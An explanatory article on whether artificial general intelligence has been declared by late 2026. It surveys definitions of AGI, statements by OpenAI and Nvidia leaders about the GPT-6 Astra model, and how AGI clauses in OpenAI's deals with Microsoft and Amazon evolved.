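# Has artificial general intelligence been declared, and what would a declaration say about AI agents?

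## What AGI means and what counts as declaring it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability at or above the human level. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does only one kind of task. Researchers and companies disagree about how broad the ability has to be, which humans to compare it with, and what test would settle the matter. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers several closely related meanings because no precise definition has won broad acceptance. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that he personally thought the field was there, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. What these statements mean depends on how AGI is defined and on what kind of act a declaration is.

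### Where the term came from

According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), AI research began with the aim of building machines that think, learn and reason the way people do, which is what John McCarthy meant when he coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955. Building them proved far harder than he expected, and over the following decades researchers turned to programs that solve one type of problem at a time. Much of the intelligence in such a program belongs to the programmer, who works out the method for reaching the goal, which the machine then carries out.

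The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote for a conference in 1997. He warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a runaway arms race. He defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can stand in for a human in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared whether they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle.

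The people who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* credits Legg, Goertzel and Peter Voss jointly. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use a few years later. He had decided against "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He liked that "general" recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests, but conceded that the word was problematic because no real intelligence is completely general.

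A conference series that started in 2006 spread the term among researchers, who were for some time a small and unfashionable group. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s were seen as cranks. Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI's founders made AGI their explicit mission in late 2015, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the same goal. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the idea helped OpenAI raise billions and underpinned its partnership with Microsoft. Corporate adoption affected the term's meaning. Many definitions now come from the firms that sell the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that a company's definition becomes entangled with the features of its own most advanced model.

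The best-known company definition is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets two conditions. The system must be autonomous, so a model that drafts an excellent contract only while a lawyer steers it at every turn does not qualify. It must also outperform people at most of the work that people pay for. A system can meet either condition without the other. An automatic warehouse runs for days unattended but does only one job, while a chatbot might give better answers than most professionals but still need someone to ask each question and act on the reply.

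OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify a test for AGI or who would judge whether it has been reached. It also doesn't say whether physical labour counts or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but didn't define AGI.

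### What the definitions measure

Most definitions of AGI are based on economic work, the range of mental abilities, the speed of learning new skills, or similarity to a human, and some combine these.

The Charter is the standard example of a definition by economic work. A similar term from expert surveys is "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains as systems able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Unlike the Charter's definition, this one counts occupations instead of economic value and requires only that the machine match people. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. Other definitions are based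 on the system's effects, such as profits or the growth of the world economy, instead of its abilities. Work is a useful measure because anyone can in principle observe it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that this measure reduces scientific and social questions to purely economic ones.

A second group of researchers borrows psychologists' long-standing division of human thinking into separate abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AGI is an AI that equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition supported by a large body of test data, split general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception,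 and adapted existing psychological tests to AI. Google DeepMind researchers set out a comparable taxonomy in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). This approach produces a profile of abilities, so strong mathematics doesn't hide a weak memory. It also separates breadth from level, which people often confuse. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (systems that learn to predict text) were general but barely articulate.

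François Chollet raises a different objection, that a system with enough training data or built-in knowledge can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be helpless at a new one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusting for its built-in knowledge, how much experience it received, and how far the tasks lie from that experience. Suppose two programs reach the same strength at an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred matches and the other after ten million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people and hard to solve from memory, apply this idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.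 Definitions based on performance instead risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

Nearly every definition of AGI compares the system with humans, but some make similarity to humans the main criterion. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* describes AGI as adaptive systems with the general cognitive capabilities typical of humans, and one of the meanings in *Generative AI vs. AGI* is having "the same rough sort of general intelligence as humans". A system could earn a great deal of money and still fail this criterion if it got its results in a way no person does and broke down where no person would. Some people go further and take AGI to require consciousness, which Gubrud had expressly left out. The standard also depends on which human is chosen, since the typical worker, the competent adult and the best expert differ greatly in ability. As Goldman notes of the early definitions,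 somebody has to decide who counts as competent.

### Five acts that pass for a declaration

Headlines about "declaring AGI" cover several acts that differ in who performs them and what follows from them.

The simplest kind of declaration is a personal opinion. "For me personally, I do think we're there," Brockman said in September, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter article. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has also speculated that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI, citing coding ability comparable to that of her company's top engineers. Such remarks are evidence of what well-placed people believe, but the speakers don't need a definition of AGI to make them and often have a commercial interest in the answer.

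A company makes a formal claim when it adopts a statement as its own position, for instance in a signed announcement or a filing, so that others can hold it to the wording. It is sometimes unclear whether a statement qualifies. Brockman was speaking as OpenAI's president at a press briefing for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. But when someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from the news site The New Stack in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). That answer is hard to read as a formal claim, yet Live Science's headline, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, attributes one to the company.

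A determination under a contract is different because money or rights change hands. "AGI" then means whatever the parties have agreed, which need not resemble any scientist's definition. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a clause. Goldman reported in August 2025 that Microsoft would lose some access to future technology if the board of OpenAI's nonprofit declared AGI. The companies rewrote their deal in April 2026, and Brockman said in September that the contractual trigger no longer existed.

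Outside experts can also verify a claim of AGI by testing the system themselves against a definition its maker does not control. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested Astra on the newest of them, ARC-AGI-3, and reported very high scores. The test verified only those scores. The foundation's organisers said that even a perfect result would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules are not as open-ended as the real world.

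Finally, a forecasting question about AGI can resolve. Forecasters estimate the date by which AGI will exist, and the question includes resolution criteria, the rules for judging later whether it does. A "yes" means that a system met those rules, even if many researchers would not yet call it AGI. The choice of rules also strongly affects the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that much of the apparent disagreement over dates comes from differences in definition.

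### Capability and reliability

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Suppose a traveller asks one to book a return flight from Leeds to Lisbon for under £200, with no extras. The model cannot open a web page by itself. The software around it, called the harness, sends it the request and a list of tools. The model replies with an instruction, such as a search for flights on a certain date. The harness runs the search and returns the results, and the model chooses its next step. This loop continues until the agent has paid or given up. The harness also determines what the model remembers between steps. If "no extras" drops out of that memory, the model may accept the insurance the airline offers at checkout. A harness that requires the traveller's approval before any payment would let the traveller catch the mistake.

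A result therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Live Science reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a specialised harness called the Provider Adapter, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A travel benchmark might have two hundred booking requests on imitation airline sites, with a point for each correct flight. Benchmarks let people compare agents, but they measure only what the scoring rule covers. An agent that booked the right flight and added an unrequested £30 seat upgrade would get full marks unless the rule also checked the price. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give other reasons why benchmark scores are a poor guide to real use, such as test material leaking into a model's training data.

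If the agent books the flight correctly once, it has shown a capability, meaning it can do the task on at least some attempts. Reliability is how consistently it does the task correctly and within its instructions, over repeated attempts and under changed conditions, such as a redesigned website or a sold-out flight. The traveller needs the right ticket every time, with no unrequested purchases. An agent that gets nine bookings in ten right looks impressive in a demonstration, but if its errors are independent, its chance of completing ten bookings in a row without a mistake is only about 35% (0.9^10).

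Definitions of AGI differ on whether they explicitly require reliability. In Voss's account of the early-2000s definition, which Goldman quotes, an AGI system can learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". The Charter's definition does not include the word "reliably". One reader may take its phrase "highly autonomous" to imply reliability, since nobody can leave an erratic worker unattended. Another may count a system as outperforming humans when its average result is better, even if its rare failures are ones that no human travel agent would make.

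## What has been declared, and by whom

OpenAI does not appear to have formally declared AGI as of 4 December 2026. Just before the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI was "sort of" here and that declaring it would not matter. On the day of the release, Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally thought AGI was here, but he did not make this the company's position. Three days later, Jensen Huang wrote flatly that AGI had arrived, referring to a model that Nvidia had not built. No outside body is known to have confirmed that Astra, or any other system, is AGI.

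### Claims made before Astra

Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, noted that no one could agree on what that meant. In the interview, Huang defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, reports that an agent would qualify by making an app that went viral and was briefly worth a billion dollars, even if it then faded. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

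Huang's test is easy to check because it depends only on whether such a company exists. But it is a weak test of generality, because one lucky app would pass it. It had not been met in September, when the technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that an AI-built billion-dollar business was still "a hypothetical".

Brockman was more cautious that spring. Around the start of April, describing how close he thought AGI was, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought it would still be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at some that people find easy. He would count it as AGI if its minimum level of ability were high enough to do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. This is a rough criterion, and he gave no way to measure that minimum.

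In late July, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026) quoted Altman as saying on another podcast that "we are now in the singularity". The singularity traditionally means a period in which machine intelligence improves technology so fast that people can no longer predict what comes next, whereas AGI describes a system's abilities. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, spoke about AGI itself in August. In a conversation published as *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he explained why he believed society might already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it.

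Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but said a few days later that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He conceded that actual AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs. He later gave an interview for the Sources podcast, which was due out on 1 September according to Sources' *Trailer*, two days before Astra. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in the interview. He also said that many people would look at current models and decide that AGI was here, and that it was "close, at least". Asked how significant a declaration would be, he said there wasn't any significance, and that people at OpenAI talked more about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence.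 If progress is continuous, there is no particular day on which a company could announce that AGI had arrived.

### The briefing of 3 September

GPT-6 Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship model. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, its hallmark is "computer use": the model works a computer much as a person does, filling in forms, moving through spreadsheets and browsing web pages. Earlier agents often relied on connectors, code that links a model to one application, and could not reach software that didn't support them. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes OpenAI's demonstration video, in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

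Astra clearly improved on Sol, but unevenly. According to OpenAI figures reported by the newspaper Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows, Astra more than doubled Sol's score but still scored only 41.4%. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, in its largest training run so far. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. At this level, a model can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore withheld Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions from most users and released the model first to a limited group of organisations.

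At the launch briefing, Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. He thought that if people asked in a couple of years when it was created, the answer would be "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". He also said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. These remarks concern what other people might sensibly conclude, and someone could accept all of them while doubting that Astra is AGI.

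When asked about a formal declaration, Brockman said AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which was neither a yes nor a no. Android Authority, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), takes this to mean that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI, which is the most natural reading. Brockman's personal view was firmer. He thought AGI was here, though he left readers to decide whether the model qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which several headlines used.

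OpenAI's written materials support the same reading. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has the heading "A new generation of intelligence", introduces Astra as the smartest model in the world, and then reports its benchmark results. Goldstuck observes in *AI is now superior to humans* that the page does not declare Astra to be AGI, and Business Standard likewise found no formal claim in the launch materials. The company's official account also avoided the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI could easily have put the claim in writing that day if it had wanted to commit itself.

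Brockman almost certainly said "For me personally, I do think we're there" on the call with reporters. Android Authority places the sentence there, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays a shorter version, "I think we're there", from the Washington Post's report of what he told journalists. The AGI Society, a research association, links the sentence to an interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, but the transcript, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, does not contain it.

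The mix-up matters because Brockman was more tentative in the interview, which he recorded before the launch. He said that "in some ways" the world was now in the AGI era. He predicted that "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold" with Astra, the model before it or the model after it, which leaves open whether Astra meets that threshold.

Accounts also differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web states that he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" and attributes it to the Charter, but the Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Constantin's article gives the phrase as background, outside the quotation marks around Brockman's words. Forlini, reporting on the same briefing, explains AGI with a version of the economic definition instead. Most likely, Brockman didn't give a definition and journalists supplied one.

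Brockman came nearest to one in the Stratechery interview, when the interviewer proposed that AGI requires a model that keeps learning after its release. It didn't matter to him whether memories were stored inside the model or in notes it wrote to itself, as long as the system could learn from its user and adapt to that person's needs. He didn't say how well it would have to do this, or how anyone would check.

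### Huang's post of 6 September

"AGI has arrived," Huang wrote on X on the Sunday after the launch, congratulating OpenAI. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI" the day before. Huang said the model was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and promised that 400,000 more would follow. In an earlier version of the post, which he deleted, he had said 300,000 were used in training.

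Roytburg counts two earlier AGI declarations by Huang, while TechSpot (2026) calls the September post his second of the year. Both counts can be right if one of the earlier two predates 2026. In March, according to TechSpot, Huang gave the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw as his reason, whereas in September he pointed to Astra. He did not mention the billion-dollar company again or offer another definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

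Huang also had a commercial interest. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, The Next Web reports, and the 400,000 chips he announced are future sales. His claim may still be true, but this interest makes his word alone weak evidence, and the post contained little other evidence on whether Astra is AGI.

That day, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

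Financial markets gave no clear signal either. On the first day of trading after the post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which is closely tied to OpenAI's fortunes, rose by 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor signal because they reflect too many things. He would look instead at real interest rates (rates after inflation), which by his rule of thumb should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth that investors expect. If investors expected AGI to raise growth to 10% a year soon, real rates would be near 10%. They were far below that, and barely moved when Astra was released.

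### The AGI Society's review

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, examines the statements by Brockman and Huang. It found that neither man had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold", so the reviewers compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades.

Some of these tests are old and informal. To pass Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine must converse like a human. To pass the Lovelace Test, it must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires it to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The reviewers also included newer measures, such as the ARC-AGI benchmarks and the length of task that a model can finish alone, as well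 as work on robots and self-driving cars. They also included ten very different tasks listed by Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, who regard success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society's table cites evidence from earlier GPT models, which supports a claim about Astra only indirectly. Most of the direct results came from OpenAI's own reports, though ARC-AGI-3 was tested independently. The society found no generally accepted empirical test of AGI, so even with a complete table, readers would have had to decide how much weight to give each row.

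The reviewers also warned against adding together what different systems can do. A claim that "AGI has arrived" with a particular model has to rest on what that model can do. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable, unreleased model had produced the proof and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. The result may show how strong OpenAI's research is, but it is not evidence that Astra can solve such a problem.

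### What kind of declaration each statement was

The main statements all count as personal opinions, though they differ in strength and in whether the speaker gave a standard.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Statement | Standard given | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Huang | AGI has been achieved | An agent that creates a $1 billion company | Personal opinion |
| Around 1 April | Brockman | "70 to 80% there" | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | Personal opinion that AGI is near |
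| 1 September | Altman | "Sort of" here, or close | None; he called the term poorly defined | Personal opinion, hedged |
| 3 September | Brockman | "I do think we're there" | None | Personal opinion, given at a company event |
| 6 September | Huang | "AGI has arrived" | None | Personal opinion about another company's model |

Brockman's September remark comes closest to a formal company claim because of his office and the occasion, but he presented the view as his own. Huang hedged less, but he could not speak formally for OpenAI. Once OpenAI and Microsoft had rewritten their deal, a formal finding under the contract that AGI had been reached was no longer possible. Whether any of these remarks could settle a forecasting question depends on that question's written rules.

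No outside organisation has verified the claim either. The ARC Prize Foundation said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and the AGI Society reviewed existing results without running its own tests. The research firm Forrester gave the opinion that AGI had arrived, but it judged the result "just barely competent" and thought Huang's version of the claim sounded more like marketing than measurement.

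Altman later made large claims about AI without calling it AGI. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in the autumn, he said that AI was now mostly smarter than the smartest scientists, which had not been true at the start of the year, according to 24 Kanal's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*. On 1 December he told an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's report of that talk, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), includes no declaration of AGI. Neither Brockman nor Huang is known to have withdrawn what he said in September.

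## When a declaration had legal force: the OpenAI and Microsoft agreement

From July 2019 to April 2026, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made part of their business depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. During those years the companies changed who could decide this and how, and what Microsoft stood to lose.

### The 2019 licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising new AI technologies. OpenAI said in its own announcement that it intended to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing was meant to pay for building AGI, and that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

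The contract took its definition of AGI almost word for word from OpenAI's Charter. The public could not read the contract until 2026, when the 36-page agreement became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as *The Verge* reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

OpenAI's nonprofit board would apply this definition. In November 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that the board's six members would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology". Under that wording, Microsoft would presumably have kept its rights to the older models and had no claim on the one the board identified as AGI. This is a smaller loss than some later accounts describe, in which Microsoft's rights to all of OpenAI's technology would have lapsed.

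Even the narrower version put Microsoft in a weak position, because it was building its own products on OpenAI's models and OpenAI would decide when Microsoft stopped getting new ones. The definition gave Microsoft little protection. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. It also asks whether anyone could measure a system's performance at such work before it is deployed, or while legal or ethical concerns are slowing its deployment.

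### The $100 billion test

The companies made a new agreement in 2023 but did not publish it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by the technology news site The Information that the agreement contained a financial test. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion. The figure comes from The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

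When OpenAI set up its profit-making arm, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which emerged in court, set a target return of $92 billion. A dossier on the lawsuit, *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, cites a court order for the breakdown: $20 billion on the first $1 billion invested, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the $10 billion that Microsoft added in January 2023.

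The $100 billion figure therefore probably came from adding up what investors were due. This makes sense in a financing deal, since Microsoft could not lose access to new technology until that technology was capable of paying investors in full. The reported test did not necessarily replace the Charter's wording. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, which summarises the same report, mentions both, and the phrase "only when" suggests that the profit test was an extra condition.

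Profit is a poor measure of generality. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that only chose which advertisements to show people, while a system that could do every office job might earn far less if competitors sold something similar at cost. Profit doesn't measure dependability either. Suppose a travel company's booking agent buys the wrong ticket one time in ten. If refunds are cheap and customers keep coming back, the agent can make a lot of money without becoming more accurate.

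The $100 billion profit test was also less concrete than it appears. The reported wording required the *ability* to generate profits of that size, which OpenAI could have tried to prove with a forecast. Actual profits of that size were a long way off, since OpenAI projected revenue of only $4 billion for 2024.

### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's approval. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that June that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. Fortune (2025) described reported worries at Microsoft that OpenAI, which could decide the matter alone, might declare AGI prematurely.

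The two companies reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) published a summary of the terms that did not name the panel's members or give them a definition of AGI to apply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted at the time that the procedure and the definition were unclear.

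Verification would have had three main effects:

- **Revenue share:** OpenAI would no longer have owed Microsoft a share of its new revenue, which press reports put at about 20%.
- **Research:** Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models. These rights were due to end after 2030 in any case.
- **Exclusivity:** Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would have stopped being exclusive. Azure would also have lost its exclusive hold on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. The summary has this exclusivity lasting "until" AGI, without specifying whether a declaration was enough or the panel had to confirm it.

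Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. This was the largest change from the earlier terms. Microsoft could still lose money and exclusivity after a declaration, but it could no longer lose access to OpenAI's best model.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their partnership had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same, but they did not quote the definition. It is not publicly known whether the definition still included the $100 billion test.

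### The amendment of April 2026

Two months later the companies changed the deal again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information, they renegotiated because Microsoft feared that OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, would breach the existing contract.

The summary that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April does not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a revenue share through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, which The Decoder reports had been 20% of what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI's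 models on Azure.

Willison and the journalist Mary Jo Foley, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), both concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in force. They inferred this from a short public summary, but Brockman's remark in September that the contractual trigger no longer existed supports their conclusion. The summary doesn't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, which under the October terms could end early if the panel verified AGI. If that provision had survived, a declaration would still have had some effect, but Brockman's remark suggests that it didn't survive.

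### What Brockman's remarks would have triggered

Brockman's statements at the Astra launch show how much the terms had changed. The table compares the effect of his personal opinion with what would have followed if OpenAI had formally declared Astra to be AGI and met the contract's conditions.

| Terms | Brockman's personal opinion | A valid formal declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No effect, because the decision belonged to the board | Microsoft's licence would not have covered Astra |
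| October 2025 | No effect, because the panel could only verify a declaration by OpenAI | Revenue share, research rights and exclusivity would have ended; Microsoft would have kept Astra through 2032 |
| April 2026 | No effect | No known effect |

Under the 2023 terms, a valid declaration would apparently also have required evidence that OpenAI's systems could generate the $100 billion. Under the October terms, the panel could have refused to verify the claim, and Microsoft would then have kept receiving its share.

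At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI owed Microsoft $2 billion for every $10 billion of covered revenue. Under the October terms, a verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's share of later revenue, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. The April amendment removed this incentive, so Brockman's opinion in September was probably not a move against Microsoft.

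All the known triggers in the agreement determined who would receive money or who could use the technology. The published terms did not require anyone to check whether an AI agent followed its instructions or got the same task right every time. The panel might have chosen to check this, but a customer could not have learned even from a verified declaration whether the panel had done so.

### The Charter and the Amazon investment

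In its Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. If OpenAI declared its own model to be AGI, that would not trigger this promise, which applies only when a rival is ahead. The promise is a public pledge, not a term in a commercial contract like Microsoft's, and the Charter doesn't name an outside judge of how close a rival has come.

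Amazon's investment in OpenAI may include an AGI condition, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. In February 2026, while the two companies were still negotiating, The Information reported, citing three people involved, that $35 billion of a planned $50 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. Amazon then announced that it would invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met".

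According to GeekWire's examination of Amazon's filings with the US financial regulator, Amazon can invest the remaining money in OpenAI whenever it likes, but must do so if OpenAI lists on the stock market or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon would have five business days to buy the remaining shares. The definition of this event is blacked out in the public version of the filing, and The Verge and others have speculated that it refers to AGI.

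GeekWire took a comment by Altman as a sign that Amazon's investment does not depend on AGI. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC. But his comment does not rule out a funding milestone tied to AGI. Microsoft's old clause would have ended rights when OpenAI reached AGI, whereas a funding milestone would release money and the deal would continue. If neither event occurs and Amazon has not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028, its obligation expires.

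## The case that AGI has arrived

Brockman and Huang gave opinions without defining AGI, but others have argued in more detail that it already exists. Their main argument compares machines with individual people, who count as generally intelligent even though each makes mistakes and knows little about most subjects. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made this case in *Nature* in February, seven months before OpenAI released Astra. Its four authors work on philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego.

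### The argument from human imperfection

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Set out as numbered premises, their argument is roughly this:

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. No individual human is free of error, expert in every field or able to do every cognitive task. General intelligence therefore requires competence across many areas, with real depth in them, but not perfection or universal mastery.
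3. People judge whether someone else is generally intelligent from what that person says and does, without looking inside the brain. The same kind of evidence should count for a machine.
4. The best large language models supply more of this evidence than people normally ask of one another.
5. Therefore, these models have general intelligence too.

The authors add that a machine can have general intelligence without thinking like a human or surpassing humans. They accept that no exact threshold exists, but think people can still recognise clear cases, such as humans.

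Johnson explains in an article for the university that the evidence for the fourth premise comes in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which Turing's imitation game tests. In March 2025, other researchers at the university found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the authors don't require of a machine because few humans ever achieve it. They concluded that the best models had already reached the middle tier.

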